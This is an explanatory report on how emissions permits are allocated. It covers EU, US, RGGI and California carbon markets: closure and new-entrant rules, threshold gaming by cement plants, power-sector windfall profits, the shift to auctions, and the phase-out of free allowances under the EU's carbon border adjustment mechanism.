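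A windfall can also be hard to tell from a reward for investment. Producers of direct reduced iron, which does not require a blast furnace, receive 1.248 free allowances per tonne of iron but emit only about 0.39 tonnes of CO2. Sandbag (2026) calls the difference a windfall, worth about €65 per tonne of iron at €75.36 an allowance. That description is fair for an existing plant, but the same €65 gives a company deciding whether to replace a blast furnace a reason to build the cleaner plant.

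The import charge also does not protect exporters. A European steelmaker selling in Asia competes with producers who may pay little or nothing for carbon, and as it receives fewer free permits, it has less to offset the difference. Any leakage through lost exports would not have shown up in studies of the years when permits were cheap and mostly given away.

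## How were new plants, closing plants and growing firms treated?

A baseline of past emissions reflects an industry as it used to be, but within a few years some plants close, new ones open, and some firms outgrow their rivals. American and European governments dealt with these changes in opposite ways. Under the US Acid Rain Program, new power stations generally got no allowances and had to buy them, while owners who shut old stations kept their allowances. In the EU, all 25 member states reserved some allowances for new plants, and most took away a plant's future allowances when it closed.

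Unlike the European rule, the American rule gives nobody a reason to keep a bad plant open or build an unnecessary one, because the allocation stays the same whatever the owner does. But it can look unfair. *The Ten-Year Rule* (Åhman, Burtraw and colleagues, 2005) puts the likely objection as a question: "Why give allowances to somebody who doesn't need them?" European governments also wanted to keep factories, jobs and tax revenue at home. None of them wanted to let owners leave with their allowances while neighbouring countries offered investors free ones.

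### Keeping an old plant open

Suppose an old coal plant emits 300,000 tonnes of CO2 a year. It ran more in the baseline years, so it gets 400,000 free permits, worth €8 million at €20 each. Before counting permits, its running costs exceed its sales by €1 million a year.

Under the American rule, the owner gets the €8 million in permits whether or not the plant runs. Running it would use up €6 million of them and lose another €1 million on operations, so the owner closes it. Under the European rule, an owner who closes the plant gets no permits. An owner who keeps it running gets €8 million in permits, uses €6 million of them, loses €1 million on operations and ends up €1 million ahead.

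This plant would have closed without a carbon price. Ellerman (2006), in *New Entrant and Closure Provisions*, showed more generally that when a plant's emissions have fallen below its free allocation, a closure rule gives the owner more reason to keep it open than if there were no carbon price.

Rules for closing plants varied by country. Germany treated a plant as closed once its emissions fell below 10% of the baseline, and cut its allocation in proportion if they fell below 60%. Sweden and the Netherlands let owners of closed plants keep their allowances until the end of the trading phase. Some countries, including Germany, let an owner transfer allowances from a closed plant to a new one, which made closing less costly.

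These rules seem to have kept plants open longer. Verde, Graf and Jong (2019), in *Installation entries and exits in the EU ETS*, found that exits bunched in 2007 and 2012, the last years of the first two phases. They modelled exits statistically, using data on plants, their owners and the wider economy, and concluded that closure rules had most likely delayed exits, especially in phase 2.

### Subsidies for new plants

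Free permits for a new plant subsidise building it. In the EU's early phases, a new plant's yearly allocation did not change once the government had granted it, so the plant still faced the full permit price for every tonne it emitted. Ellerman concluded that the main effect would be too much capacity. Emissions from electricity could fall or rise, because a new gas plant might replace an old coal plant or a wind farm that would otherwise have been built.

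The subsidy could be large. Denmark offered new power stations 1,710 allowances a year for each megawatt of capacity, worth €34,200 at €20 each. Ellerman assumed that an efficient gas plant cost €600 per kilowatt to build, with a yearly charge of 15% for interest and depreciation. That comes to €90,000 per megawatt, of which the allowances would cover 38%. (Ellerman gave the yearly charge as €75,000 and so put the share at almost half.)

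Many countries also gave more permits to plants that used dirtier fuel. In France, Germany and Poland, new coal plants got the most permits per kilowatt. The table compares a new coal plant with a new gas plant, each with 1,000 megawatts of capacity and running at 60% of it. It uses the rates that *Allocation, Incentives and Distortions* (Neuhoff, Keats Martínez and Sato, 2006) assumed in its simulations, and assumes that each plant's actual emissions match the rate for its fuel.

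| | New coal plant | New gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions per MWh | 0.75 tonnes | 0.35 tonnes |
| Yearly permit cost at €20 a tonne | €79 million | €37 million |
| Free permits at fuel-specific rates | €79 million | €37 million |
| Cost left to the investor | €0 | €0 |
| Free permits at a uniform rate of 0.35 | €37 million | €37 million |
| Cost left to the investor | €42 million | €0 |

The fuel-specific reserve gives the coal plant €42 million a year more than the gas plant. This exactly cancels the coal plant's extra permit cost, so an investor choosing between the two can ignore the carbon price. A wind farm generating as much electricity would get nothing from this reserve, but would get €37 million a year if the uniform rate applied to every technology.

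Germany guaranteed new plants free allowances for up to 14 years, and companies there planned many new coal plants. Pahle, Fan and Schill (2011), in *How emission certificate allocations distort fossil investments*, modelled the choice investors faced when the scheme began. They found that the expected windfall from free allowances covered more than half the capital cost of a hard-coal plant. In their model, investors would mostly have chosen gas under full auctioning or a single benchmark based on the best available technology.

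Free permits were not the only reason to build coal plants. Coal had a cost advantage over gas, and in the model a shorter guarantee would not have made investors switch to gas. Gas prices had been rising, and Germany would need other sources of electricity to replace the nuclear stations it planned to close. The model shows that the allocation rules could tip the choice towards coal, but not how many coal plants were built because of them.

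The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Impact of CO2 quota allocation to new entrants in the electricity market* forecasts that if countries kept the 2005–07 rules, investment would shift from gas and renewables to coal, adding 40 million tonnes of CO2 a year in the long term. With permits at €20, the total cost to the economy would be almost €5 billion. At €40, the subsidy for a fossil-fuel plant would exceed the cost of building it. Under a fixed cap, other emitters would have to make up for the extra emissions, which would raise the permit price further.

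### When both rules apply

Some governments defended reserving permits for new plants as a way to offset closure rules. If old plants keep their permits only by staying open, new plants may also need permits to compete.

Åhman and colleagues showed why it is hard to set the right rules for new and closing plants, using typical costs for American plants and a permit price of €18. An old coal plant costs €28 per MWh to run, plus €20 for permits, while a new wind farm costs €41, so the wind farm is €7 cheaper. But if the coal plant's owner would lose €20 of free permits per MWh by closing it, keeping it open appears to cost only €28. Giving the wind farm the same €7 of permits per MWh as a new gas plant reduces its cost to €34, which is still more than the coal plant's €28. To restore the original ranking, the government would have to give new plants as much per MWh as it takes from the plants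 that close.

Neuhoff and colleagues tested combinations of the two rules in a model of Britain's power system, with the permit price held at €20. The results cover 2005–17.

| Rules | Old capacity retired | Average yearly emissions |
|---|---|---|
| No carbon price | 0.6 GW | 226 million tonnes |
| Auctioning (or one-off grandfathering) | 10.6 GW | 178 million tonnes |
| Closure rule, no reserve | 3.3 GW | 187 million tonnes |
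| Closure rule and reserve | 3.7 GW | 180 million tonnes |
| Reserve, no closure rule | 20.6 GW | 170 million tonnes |

The reserve alone nearly doubled plant retirements compared with auctioning, because subsidised gas plants replaced old ones. When a closure rule was added, most of the old plants stayed open.

Favouring coal in the reserve made no difference in these runs, because nobody built coal plants at the assumed gas price. When Neuhoff and colleagues raised the gas price and assumed that coal's generous allocation would not shrink over time, average emissions rose to 241 million tonnes, more than with no carbon price. Some of that increase may come from the higher gas price rather than the permits. Still, favouring coal could raise emissions substantially when gas is more expensive.

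### Expecting the next baseline

Closure and entry rules affect a few large decisions, while updating can affect how hard a plant runs every day. Even without a formal updating rule, a firm can respond this way if it suspects the government will use this year's figures in a later allocation.

In the windfall-profit example, the coal plant uses €18 of permits per MWh and the gas plant uses €8. If their owners expect each MWh generated today to bring them permits in the next phase, at 0.75 for coal and 0.35 for gas, then an extra MWh earns the coal plant €15 and the gas plant €7, ignoring the delay. This shrinks the coal plant's disadvantage in permit costs from €10 to €2 per MWh, so it runs more. If the owners think there is only an even chance that today's output will count, the expected reward is half as large.

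In the British model, updating with these two rates raised average emissions from 178 to 215 million tonnes, which cancelled about three-quarters of the reduction from the carbon price. When coal and gas earned the same 0.35 permits per MWh, emissions stayed at 178 million tonnes. The uniform rate worked like a subsidy for all electricity, so it lowered prices without favouring coal. But the model held demand for electricity fixed, so it left out the extra electricity people would use at lower prices.

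Several governments promised not to update their baselines. Neuhoff and colleagues doubted that they could keep this promise, since it was hard to imagine a government in 2011 giving allowances to a power station that had closed in 2003. In May 2006 the Commission announced that it would use 2005 emissions to judge the national plans for phase 2. In the US, by contrast, a 2005 rule still based SO2 allowances on the Acid Rain Program's 1985–87 baseline, as Åhman and colleagues noted. Congress had set that baseline once, while EU governments had to negotiate a new allocation for every phase.

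The evidence that firms had reason to inflate their baselines is stronger than the evidence that they did so. Firms in Los Angeles got generous allocations by choosing their best past year, which did not require them to emit anything extra. Sweden and Poland based a new plant's allocation on a forecast of its own output, and EU rules barred governments from correcting the allocation during the phase. This rewarded exaggerated forecasts, but Åhman and colleagues did not measure how much firms exaggerated. *EU ETS, Free Allocations and Activity Level Thresholds* (Branger, Ponssard and colleagues, 2015) mentions private conversations with industry representatives which suggest that new plants had an incentive to run at artificially high levels while regulators were setting their baselines. That evidence is anecdotal, but the same researchers found much stronger evidence of a related practice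 among existing cement plants.

### Cement plants and the 50% threshold

From 2013, common EU rules replaced the national ones. New plants throughout the EU received permits from a single reserve, and a new factory's allocation depended on its capacity and the benchmark for its product. An existing factory could get more permits if it expanded its capacity, but not just by running its equipment harder.

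The EU also wanted to stop giving full allocations to factories that had almost stopped producing. A factory that made at least half its baseline output kept all its free allowances for the following year. One that made between 25% and 50% of its baseline kept half, one that made between 10% and 25% kept a quarter, and one that made less than 10% got none.

These steps gave some factories a strong reason to produce more. A plant with a baseline of a million tonnes of clinker, the burnt limestone mixture that manufacturers grind to make cement, would have a full allocation of about 722,000 allowances for 2013. If demand is weak and it makes only 400,000 tonnes in 2012, it loses half of them. If it makes another 100,000 tonnes, it keeps those 361,000 allowances and emits an extra 80,000 tonnes of CO2. At €8 an allowance, it gains about €2.25 million after covering the extra emissions, or €22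 for each extra tonne of clinker, so the company can profit even if it sells the extra clinker at a loss.

Many companies responded in this way. Branger and colleagues studied 246 clinker plants in 2012, the first year whose output counted. They focused on countries such as Spain and Greece, where demand for cement had fallen by more than 30% since 2007. In these countries the thresholds should have reduced the allocation of 50 plants, but only 20 fell below them. Across the EU, companies made an estimated 6.4 million tonnes of extra clinker, about 5% of output, which added 5.8 million tonnes of CO2. The increase was 28% in Spain and 56% in Greece.

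Some companies moved production between their own plants. One Greek company raised one plant's emissions from 34% to 49% of the baseline, enough to pass the output threshold. It cut another's from 77% to 66% and stopped a third plant that had been running at 11%. Companies also exported more clinker, mainly to Africa and Latin America, and net exports from the countries with weak demand rose from 1.9 million tonnes in 2011 to 6.2 million in 2012. Some companies also put more clinker into their cement in place of cheaper, lower-emission materials.

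The estimated size of the effect depends on a model of what each plant would have produced without the thresholds. The 95% range for extra clinker is 2.3 to 10.2 million tonnes. Branger and colleagues also assumed that the extra output did not change cement prices or consumption within Europe. But companies almost certainly responded to the thresholds, because plants bunched just above the 25% and 50% levels and cement executives had confirmed the practice in interviews.

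The thresholds therefore had much less effect than intended. They reduced the cement industry's free allocation by 4%, compared with about 15% if companies had not adjusted their output. Fully output-based allocation would have reduced it by 32%, according to the published version of the paper by Branger and colleagues. Output-based allocation has no thresholds for companies to exploit, although it subsidises output.

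The EU has since moved closer to output-based allocation. According to European Commission guidance, a plant's allocation now rises or falls when its average output over two years differs from the baseline by more than 15%. A plant loses about 16% of its allowances if its output drops from 86% to 84% of the baseline, whereas under the earlier rules it lost half if its output dropped from 51% to 49%. A growing firm can also now earn more allowances without building new capacity. Allocation still changes by a small step at the 15% threshold, so a firm that expects to cross it has a reason to raise its output.

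### The ten-year rule

Åhman and colleagues proposed a compromise between a permanent baseline and rapid updating. Each year's allocation would depend on what a plant did about ten years earlier. If the 2011 allocation used average emissions in 2000–02, the 2012 allocation would use 2001–03. A plant that closed would keep receiving allowances for about ten years. A new plant would get a standard allocation for its first ten years, preferably based on its capacity, and after that its allocation would depend on its own record.

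The delay weakens the incentive because a permit that arrives in ten years is worth less than one today:

value today = permit price in ten years / (1 + discount rate)¹⁰

At a discount rate of 10%, a future permit worth €20 is worth about €7.70 today, so the delay removes around 60% of the incentive. At 5%, it is worth €12.30 and the delay removes less than 40%. A firm that expects permit prices to rise would also discount the reward less. The rule therefore reduces the incentive most for firms that are short of cash or doubt that the scheme will last.

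The ten-year rule does not remove the subsidy for building new plants, and it requires a government to keep giving permits to closed plants for a decade. Åhman and colleagues saw the rule partly as a step towards auctions, and suggested that after ten years of free permits the government could begin to sell a growing share. The EU did not adopt the rule.

### Did free permits keep newcomers out?

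The law allowed newcomers to enter. In the United States they could buy allowances from other firms or at the annual auction. In Europe they could usually claim free allowances from a reserve, and most governments handed these out first-come, first-served. Poland and Italy planned to buy more allowances on the market if their reserves ran out.

Raising money was a more plausible obstacle for newcomers. Without a reserve, the new gas plant in the earlier table would need €37 million a year for permits, while an established rival would get its permits free. Åhman and colleagues pointed out that banks charge more to lend to firms with little cash or unpredictable costs. An established company might therefore build a plant that a newcomer with the same technology could not afford. This is a good argument, but they did not measure how many newcomers had this problem. In Europe, reserves removed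 much of the disadvantage, but they also subsidised new capacity.

*Installation entries and exits in the EU ETS industrial sector* (Verde, Graf and colleagues, 2016) found that far more industrial plants left the scheme than joined it between 2005 and 2013. This does not settle the question, because a severe recession fell in those years and the EU's registry is a poor guide to entry. A plant may appear in the registry because of a change in the law or an administrative decision rather than because it is new (Florence School of Regulation, *Deliverable D2.1 Entries and Exits Technical Note*, 2025). Verde and colleagues could systematically identify real closures, but not genuinely new plants.

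A new plant does not necessarily belong to a new competitor. Neuhoff and colleagues observed that existing utilities were responsible for most new power projects, and suggested that "new project allocation" would be a better name for what the reserves provided. A reserve can therefore support a lot of construction without bringing in any new companies.

Free permits clearly made established firms richer than newcomers, but it is uncertain how many newcomers this kept out. There is better evidence that closure rules kept old plants running, which left less of the market for new ones.

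## Why did power companies lose most of their free permits?

When the EU's scheme opened in 2005, the law required governments to give away at least 95% of their permits. In December 2008, EU leaders and the European Parliament agreed that from 2013 most power companies would have to buy every permit they needed to generate electricity, while manufacturers kept most of their free permits.

### From electricity bills to windfall profits

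The complaints began with electricity prices. *Options to address concerns regarding EU ETS–induced increases in power prices* (Sijm, Hers and Wetzelaer, 2008) tracks the German price of off-peak electricity for delivery the following year. It rose from less than €30 per MWh in early 2005 to almost €50 in April 2006, while the coal needed to produce it cost about €20 throughout. When the permit price collapsed that spring, the electricity price fell by about €15.

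The scheme was also blamed for electricity price increases that had other causes. In the Netherlands, the peak price roughly doubled to more than €100 per MWh by mid-2006, but over that time a gas plant's fuel cost rose by about €35 per MWh and its permit cost by only about €10. Politicians and companies in several countries proposed changing the allocation, taxing the windfalls, or controlling the price of permits or electricity.

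Few people outside the power industry had foreseen the windfall profits. The Commission's 2000 consultation paper on emissions trading did not mention them. For *New rules, new politics, same actors*, Drew (2010) interviewed officials and lobbyists about the negotiations that followed. An official in the Commission's environment department said it had probably understood windfalls "from a textbook perspective only", and the department responsible for industry learned of them late. Eurelectric, the power companies' association, had run trading simulations in 1999 and 2000, and an official at the French company EDF confirmed that generators had expected to gain.

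Steelmakers and other heavy users of electricity had been poorly organised in those first negotiations. Once they saw their bills, they formed an alliance and lobbied hard. But they wanted cheaper electricity, which an auction doesn't provide, because generators charge customers for permits whether or not they paid for them.

Their international federation, IFIEC, therefore proposed a form of output-based allocation, in which producers receive permits for each MWh they generate. Wesselink, Klaus and colleagues explain in *The IFIEC method for the allocation of CO2 allowances* that this would limit the carbon cost of electricity to the cost of reaching a clean benchmark. Suppose producers receive 0.4 permits per MWh, and each permit costs €20. A gas plant that emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh then has no net permit cost, and a coal plant that emits 0.9 tonnes pays €10 per MWh instead of €18. When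 gas sets the electricity price, the price does not rise.

The EU rejected allocation based on current output. Delbeke, a senior European Commission official, told a US Senate committee that it would subsidise carbon-intensive production and that regulators could not check each year's output figures in time (*Auctioning under Cap and Trade*, 2009). Heavy electricity users got a law that took the windfall away from coal plants but did not lower electricity prices, although governments could compensate some of these users for the cost.

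### Who wanted auctions and who resisted

The Commission had leaned towards auctions in 2000 but retreated after criticism from industry and from governments including Germany and Britain. The European Parliament and most economists had favoured auctions all along. *Auctioning of EU ETS Phase II allowances* (Hepburn, Grubb and colleagues, 2006) set out how governments could auction the 10% of permits that the law already let them sell. WWF and Climate Action Network Europe, a coalition of environmental groups, wanted to auction every permit. The wind industry also supported auctions for the power sector, since wind farms, unlike their coal-fired rivals, needed no permits.

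Finance ministries stood to gain the most money from auctions, but there is little direct evidence of how hard they pushed for them. Government bodies that answered a Commission survey in 2005–06 generally favoured auctions. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/29/EC* (2009), let national governments keep the revenue. It says they "should" spend at least half of it on climate and energy, but lets them decide how to use it.

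Power companies did not unite to defend their free permits. *The European electricity sector and the EU ETS review* (Gullberg, 2008) reports that about a quarter of those surveyed viewed auctions favourably, and a fifth wanted them to be compulsory. Members of Eurelectric, the industry association, disagreed so much that it took no position on whether to auction more permits. It did ask that other industries face auctions too, unless they could show that competition made this unfair.

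Companies with many nuclear or hydroelectric plants had few free permits to lose, but that doesn't fully explain which companies supported auctions. E.ON, a German company with high emissions, supported a gradual move to full auctioning, while the mostly nuclear EDF wanted to auction only part of the permits. Drew suggests that some generators accepted auctions because they could keep charging customers for permits and feared that governments might otherwise regulate their profits.

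Manufacturers, by contrast, agreed that they should not have to buy permits at auction unless their foreign competitors did. Energy-intensive industries also had 8 to 12 representatives at the four meetings of the Commission's working group in 2007, while conventional power generators had two or three. Attendance is a poor measure of influence, but the January 2008 proposal did give manufacturers much more of what they had asked for.

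### Why power was the easier target

Delbeke gave two reasons for treating power companies differently. They sold electricity in a largely deregulated market, so they could pass on the cost of permits, and they had almost no competitors outside the EU.

Power companies' windfalls were also easier to see. Anyone could compare the price of electricity with the prices of coal and permits, whereas permits made up a very small part of the price of steel. CE Delft's *Does the energy intensive industry obtain windfall profits through the EU ETS?* (2010) says that the Commission was convinced of the power sector's windfalls when it chose auctions, while virtually all energy-intensive industry would qualify for free permits. Some of the difference in treatment may therefore be due to stronger evidence of power companies' windfalls rather than to larger windfalls.

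National plans had also discouraged auctions. A government that made its power companies buy permits while its neighbours gave them away would have weakened those companies' finances and encouraged investors to build elsewhere. The January 2008 proposal replaced the national totals with a single EU-wide cap, 21% below 2005 emissions by 2020, and set common rules for distributing permits. Eurelectric had itself asked for an EU-wide cap, which removed one of the best arguments against auctions.

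A single cap meant that governments had to agree on who would sell the permits and keep the money. The 2009 directive divides the permits for auction as follows:

- 88% in proportion to each country's emissions under the scheme in 2005, or its 2005–07 average if that was higher
- 10% to certain countries, mostly poorer ones, for "solidarity and growth"
- 2% to countries whose greenhouse gas emissions in 2005 were at least 20% below their Kyoto Protocol base year

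The EU had stopped giving most power companies free permits based on their past emissions, but it still used past emissions to divide most of the auction revenue among governments. A country with 10% of the baseline emissions got 8.8% of the permits to be auctioned, plus any it was due from the two portions divided by other rules.

### The exemption for coal-dependent countries

Some newer member states feared a jump in electricity prices. Article 10c of the directive let a country keep giving free permits to existing power stations if its grid had little or no connection to the main European network. A country also qualified if more than 30% of its electricity came from a single fossil fuel and its GDP per person was no more than half the EU average. Drew attributes this exemption to these countries' unusual energy markets and to the wish for a unanimous agreement. One EU insider called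 it a "fig leaf" because so few countries would qualify.

In 2013, free permits could cover at most 70% of the power sector's average 2005–07 emissions from supplying domestic consumption. The share had to fall to zero by 2020. In return, the government had to submit a plan for investments in cleaner technology, better infrastructure and a wider mix of energy sources. Where possible, these investments had to be worth as much as the free permits.

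Suppose a country's power stations emitted 100 million tonnes a year for domestic consumption in the baseline period. The government can give them 70 million free permits in 2013, worth €350 million at €5 each. It loses that much auction revenue, and the investments in the plan should add up to the same amount. But if the companies would have spent €350 million on refurbishment anyway, the free permits have led to no new investment. The directive made this more likely by letting companies count investments made from June 2009, three and a half years before the free permits began.

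The exemption also seemed unlikely to hold electricity prices down unless a government controlled prices and made companies pass on the saving. Delbeke said that its effect on prices was uncertain and that countries might make little use of it, but eight of the ten eligible countries used it.

The European Court of Auditors counted more than 479 million free permits under Article 10c from 2013 to 2018. Most of the money went into refurbishing lignite and hard-coal plants, mainly in Bulgaria, Czechia, Poland and Romania. Carbon emissions per unit of electricity generated fell much less in the countries that used the exemption than in those that did not. The countries that used it were also poorer, and many already depended heavily on coal, so the comparison does not show that the free permits caused the difference.

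In *The effect of the EU ETS free allowance allocation on energy mix*, Müller and Teixidó estimated what would have happened if Poland had auctioned the permits. They built a "synthetic Poland", a weighted average of other countries whose reliance on lignite, the most polluting kind of coal, had closely followed Poland's before 2013. If the exemption had changed Poland's energy mix, the real and synthetic versions should have diverged afterwards. They found that the shares of lignite and wind power would have been the same under auctioning.

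On this evidence, the exemption mainly moved money from the government to power companies. But permits were so cheap for most of those years that buying them would have put little pressure on Polish power stations, and we can't tell from the share of lignite whether refurbished plants burned less coal per MWh. Müller and Teixidó valued the permits that the Commission approved for 2013–19, up to 680 million of them, at more than €12 billion, including €7.4 billion for Poland. That is almost €18 each. Since the market price averaged less than €8 in every year up to 2017, governments probably gave up much less than this estimate.

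The EU extended the exemption beyond 2020 but required governments to choose the investments by competitive bidding. Only Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania planned to keep using it.

### Auctions from the start in the north-eastern United States

Ten states began to cap CO2 from power stations in 2009 under the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI). Their 2005 agreement set aside at least a quarter of the permits to benefit consumers or support energy programmes. Most states set aside much more, and the ten states together auctioned about nine-tenths of the permits.

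Most of these states had deregulated their electricity markets, so generators would have charged customers for permits they got free, just as they did in Europe. The scheme also covered no manufacturers, who might have fought for free permits. And permits were cheap. At the first auction, in September 2008, a permit for one US ton sold for $3.07, which added about $1.35 to the cost of a MWh from an efficient gas plant. In 2009 emissions were about a third below the cap. RGGI shows that a government can start with auctions, but not that power companies would have accepted them at European prices.

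### California's consignment auctions

California, whose scheme took effect in 2013, combined free permits with an auction. The method, known as consignment, works like this:

1. The state gives free permits to the utilities that deliver electricity to homes and businesses, not to the power stations that emit the CO2.
2. Each investor-owned utility must put all these permits up for sale at the state's quarterly auctions. If it also owns power stations, it has to buy permits for them like everyone else.
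3. Power stations, electricity importers, refineries and other buyers bid for these permits and the state's own permits together, and all the winners pay the same price.
4. The utility receives the proceeds from its permits and must spend them for its customers' benefit, under the supervision of the state's utility regulator. Much of the money reaches households as a fixed credit on their bills.

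Suppose a utility receives 10 million permits and sells them for $30 each. If it divides the $300 million equally among 5 million households, each gets $60. A gas plant that emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh sets the price of electricity, so the price rises by $12 per MWh. A household that uses 5 MWh a year pays $60 more for its electricity and gets $60 back. One that uses 4 MWh gains $12, and one that uses 6 MWh loses $12. Every household still saves the full $12 by using one MWh less.

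If the utility cut the price of electricity by $12 instead, the average household would be no better off and would have less reason to save electricity. Consignment lets a government decide who gets the value of the permits without deciding who uses them. Consignment works only if a regulator can make the utility hand over the money. California gave its publicly owned utilities, such as the one in Los Angeles, more freedom by letting them use free permits for their own power stations.

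The EPA had also returned the proceeds of its small Acid Rain Program auctions to companies, but those companies were the polluters themselves.

### Which explanation fits?

| | EU power sector from 2013 | RGGI | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had generators received free CO2 permits before? | Yes, from 2005 | No | No |
| Who gets most of the auction money from power permits? | National governments | State governments | Utility customers |
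| Could uncapped power stations elsewhere undercut local ones? | Rarely | Yes, from neighbouring states | Less easily, since importers need permits |

Public anger about windfalls helps explain the change in Europe, but RGGI and California auctioned permits without a windfall scandal of their own. Anger could also have led to a windfall tax or price controls, which some European politicians wanted.

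Learning is more plausible as a general explanation, because the American states could watch what was happening in Europe. But the Commission did not need the windfalls to persuade it to favour auctions. Industrial customers learned the most. Drew describes this using a theory from the political scientist James Q. Wilson. When a policy benefits a small group and spreads the cost thinly over the public, the small group usually gets its way. When the cost falls on another organised group, the two groups compete over the policy. European manufacturers had been paying for the windfalls since 2005, but only later understood this and organised.

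The need for revenue does not explain why the EU withdrew most free permits from power companies in particular, since selling permits to steelmakers would also have raised money. It explains California's policy even less well, because the state gave up the revenue from the utilities' permits.

Power companies' weak claims about carbon leakage better explain why they were treated differently from manufacturers. Wettestad (2008), in *EU energy intensive industries and emissions trading*, argues that growing agreement about windfall profits weakened the power companies' position, while fear of leakage strengthened that of manufacturers. But RGGI auctioned permits even though power stations in Pennsylvania, which had no cap, could sell electricity into the region. Low leakage risk therefore made auctions easier to defend but was not essential.

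An explanation based on how electricity prices are set fits all three cases better than any of these. In a deregulated market, the benefit of free permits goes to the owners of power stations, and the EU and most RGGI states responded by selling the permits. Where a regulator controls what utilities charge, it can make them pass the benefit to customers, as California does and as Congress expected in 1990. With only three cases, this explanation is only a reasonable guess, and it does not explain why European politicians took until 2008 to act.

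### Did free permits have to come first?

RGGI and California had no period of free permits for generators, so not every scheme needs one. Commission officials told Drew that in the EU, giving power companies free permits "was part of the compromise required for implementation". The officials were defending the Commission's own deal, but the opposition from industry, Germany and Britain was real. The Commission was also trying to set up the scheme within about four years, and a delay might have meant losing the chance.

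Free permits did not guarantee that a scheme would become law either. A US bill that would have auctioned only about 15% of its permits passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but never became law. That same year, Australia's Senate voted down a scheme that would have auctioned about half. Drew thinks the Australian scheme failed partly because its terms were generous to polluters.

The 2003 directive limited how many permits governments could auction, but the EU wisely set that limit to expire at the end of 2012. The law therefore promised power companies no free permits after that date, and in the 2008 negotiations they had to ask for an extension.

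## Why do manufacturers still receive free allowances?

Governments in the EU still give manufacturers free allowances because they fear carbon leakage, although the evidence that free allowances prevent it is weak. Current law sets an end date for only some industries. Makers of steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers and hydrogen will lose their free allowances by 2034, as a carbon charge on imports replaces the allowances. In July 2026 the Commission proposed delaying this until 2038.

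### A cement works under the present formula

Since 2026, the EU's formula has had one more term than the version given earlier:

free allowances = product benchmark × past output × leakage factor × CBAM factor × correction factor

CBAM is the carbon border adjustment mechanism, the EU's name for the import charge. The correction factor keeps the total within the number of allowances available.

Suppose a cement works made a million tonnes of clinker in a typical year between 2019 and 2023, the baseline period for 2026–30. It emits 0.8 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of clinker, and the benchmark is 0.7 allowances per tonne. Cement is on the EU's list of industries at risk of leakage, so the leakage factor is 1 and the starting figure is 700,000 allowances. The CBAM factor for 2026 is 97.5%, which reduces this to 682,500. If the correction factor is 100%, the works has to buy 117,500 allowances to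 cover its 800,000 tonnes of emissions. At €75 each, they cost €8.8 million.

The correction factor resembles the ratchet in the Acid Rain Program. EU law reserves 57% of allowances for auction, and if industry's claims exceed what is left, the Commission cuts them all by the same percentage. The factor is the share of each claim that remains after the cut. López Hernández (2026) reports in *Free allocation in the EU emissions trading system*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that it was 94% in 2013 and 78% in 2020. For 2021–25 it was 100%, meaning there was no cut. The EU can now draw on a buffer of 3% of all allowances to avoid a cut, and the most efficient 10% of plants are exempt from any cut.

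Under pure grandfathering, a dirtier plant that emitted 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of clinker would get more allowances than this one. Under the EU's formula, it gets the same 682,500 and has to buy 100,000 more. But the allocation is still proportional to past output, so a plant that made twice as much clinker in the baseline years gets twice as many allowances.

For goods without their own benchmark, the formula is closer to grandfathering. The EU has 52 product benchmarks, and for everything else it usually bases free allowances on the heat or fuel a factory used. A factory that wasted fuel in the baseline years therefore gets more allowances than an efficient rival making the same goods. Where neither heat nor fuel is a workable measure, the EU uses the factory's own past emissions from its industrial processes.

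### The leakage list

The EU decides which industries are at risk by multiplying a measure of how much an industry trades outside the EU by a measure of how much it emits per unit of value added. This test is stricter than the earlier rule, under which trade alone was enough, but the list still covers nearly all industrial emissions. If an industry as a whole fails the test, some of its products can still be listed separately, as concentrated tomato purée was.

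Industries not on the list, such as lignite mining and the casting of light metals, received 30% of the benchmark rate until 2026, and their share will fall to zero by 2030. The EU's 2009 directive set a target of ending free allowances for these low-risk industries in 2027, but a later revision moved the date to 2030.

### Replacing free allowances with a charge on imports

A 2023 EU law created the import charge that began in January 2026. Importers pay a price linked to that of EU allowances, less any carbon price already paid abroad. If importers paid in full while European producers kept all their free allowances, those producers would be protected twice. The EU is therefore phasing in the charge at the same rate as it withdraws the free allowances.

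The table follows the cement works through this timetable, with its output, emissions, benchmark and the €75 price all held constant.

| Year | CBAM factor | Free allowances | Allowances to buy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% | 682,500 | 117,500 | €9 million |
| 2028 | 90% | 630,000 | 170,000 | €13 million |
| 2030 | 51.5% | 360,500 | 439,500 | €33 million |
| 2032 | 26.5% | 185,500 | 614,500 | €46 million |
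| 2034 | 0% | 0 | 800,000 | €60 million |

An importer of clinker with the same emissions would pay as much as the European works, about €9 a tonne in 2026 and €60 in 2034. Most of the change comes after 2028, so the steepest cuts in free allowances were still ahead when industry began to lobby for a delay.

The charge doesn't cover refineries, most chemicals, glass, ceramics or paper. These industries remain on the leakage list and their free allowances have no end date, although their benchmarks shrink by 0.3% to 2.5% a year.

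### The June vote on benchmarks

Every five years the Commission updates the benchmarks to match the cleanest 10% of plants. The update for 2026–30 reduces free allocation by more than 16% on average compared with 2021. The heat and fuel benchmarks fell furthest, by 34% each, because they hit a legal limit on how fast a benchmark can shrink. The limit is 2.5% of the original value per year, or 50% over the 20 years the update covers. The previous update had already cut these two benchmarks to 76% of their original value, so lowering them to 50% is a further cut of 34%.

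Some other benchmarks rose because the Commission began to count emissions from the electricity that plants use. López Hernández says this change is worth about €4 billion to industry. Under the draft the Commission published in May, free allowances would still cover around 75% of industry's emissions on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU emissions trading benchmark overhaul may shield industry from cost surge*.

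Industry and many governments objected before the draft appeared. In February, energy-intensive companies asked the Commission to suspend further cuts. Italy wanted to freeze the old benchmarks until the EU had revised the whole scheme, and Czechia, Greece, Poland and Romania later made the same request. Spain complained that a single heat benchmark did not account for differences between industrial processes, and suggested separate values for different temperatures. This is a reasonable technical point, because a factory that needs low-pressure steam has more ways to avoid burning gas than one that needs a very hot kiln.

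On 15 June the member states approved the update, with 17 in favour, 5 against and 5 abstaining. The Commission had won their support by promising to review its method and to offer industry more free allowances in July, as Makuch (2026) reported in *EU countries back controversial ETS benchmark update after concessions*. The new benchmarks became law on 29 June, and the Commission proposed to loosen them less than three weeks later.

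### The July proposals and what became of them

On 17 July the Commission published two proposals. The smaller would slow the fall in the heat and fuel benchmarks until 2030, using all the spare free allowances that can be issued without triggering the correction factor. The European Parliament's summary of that proposal gives a figure of around 80 million allowances, consistent with the Commission's estimate of €6 billion.

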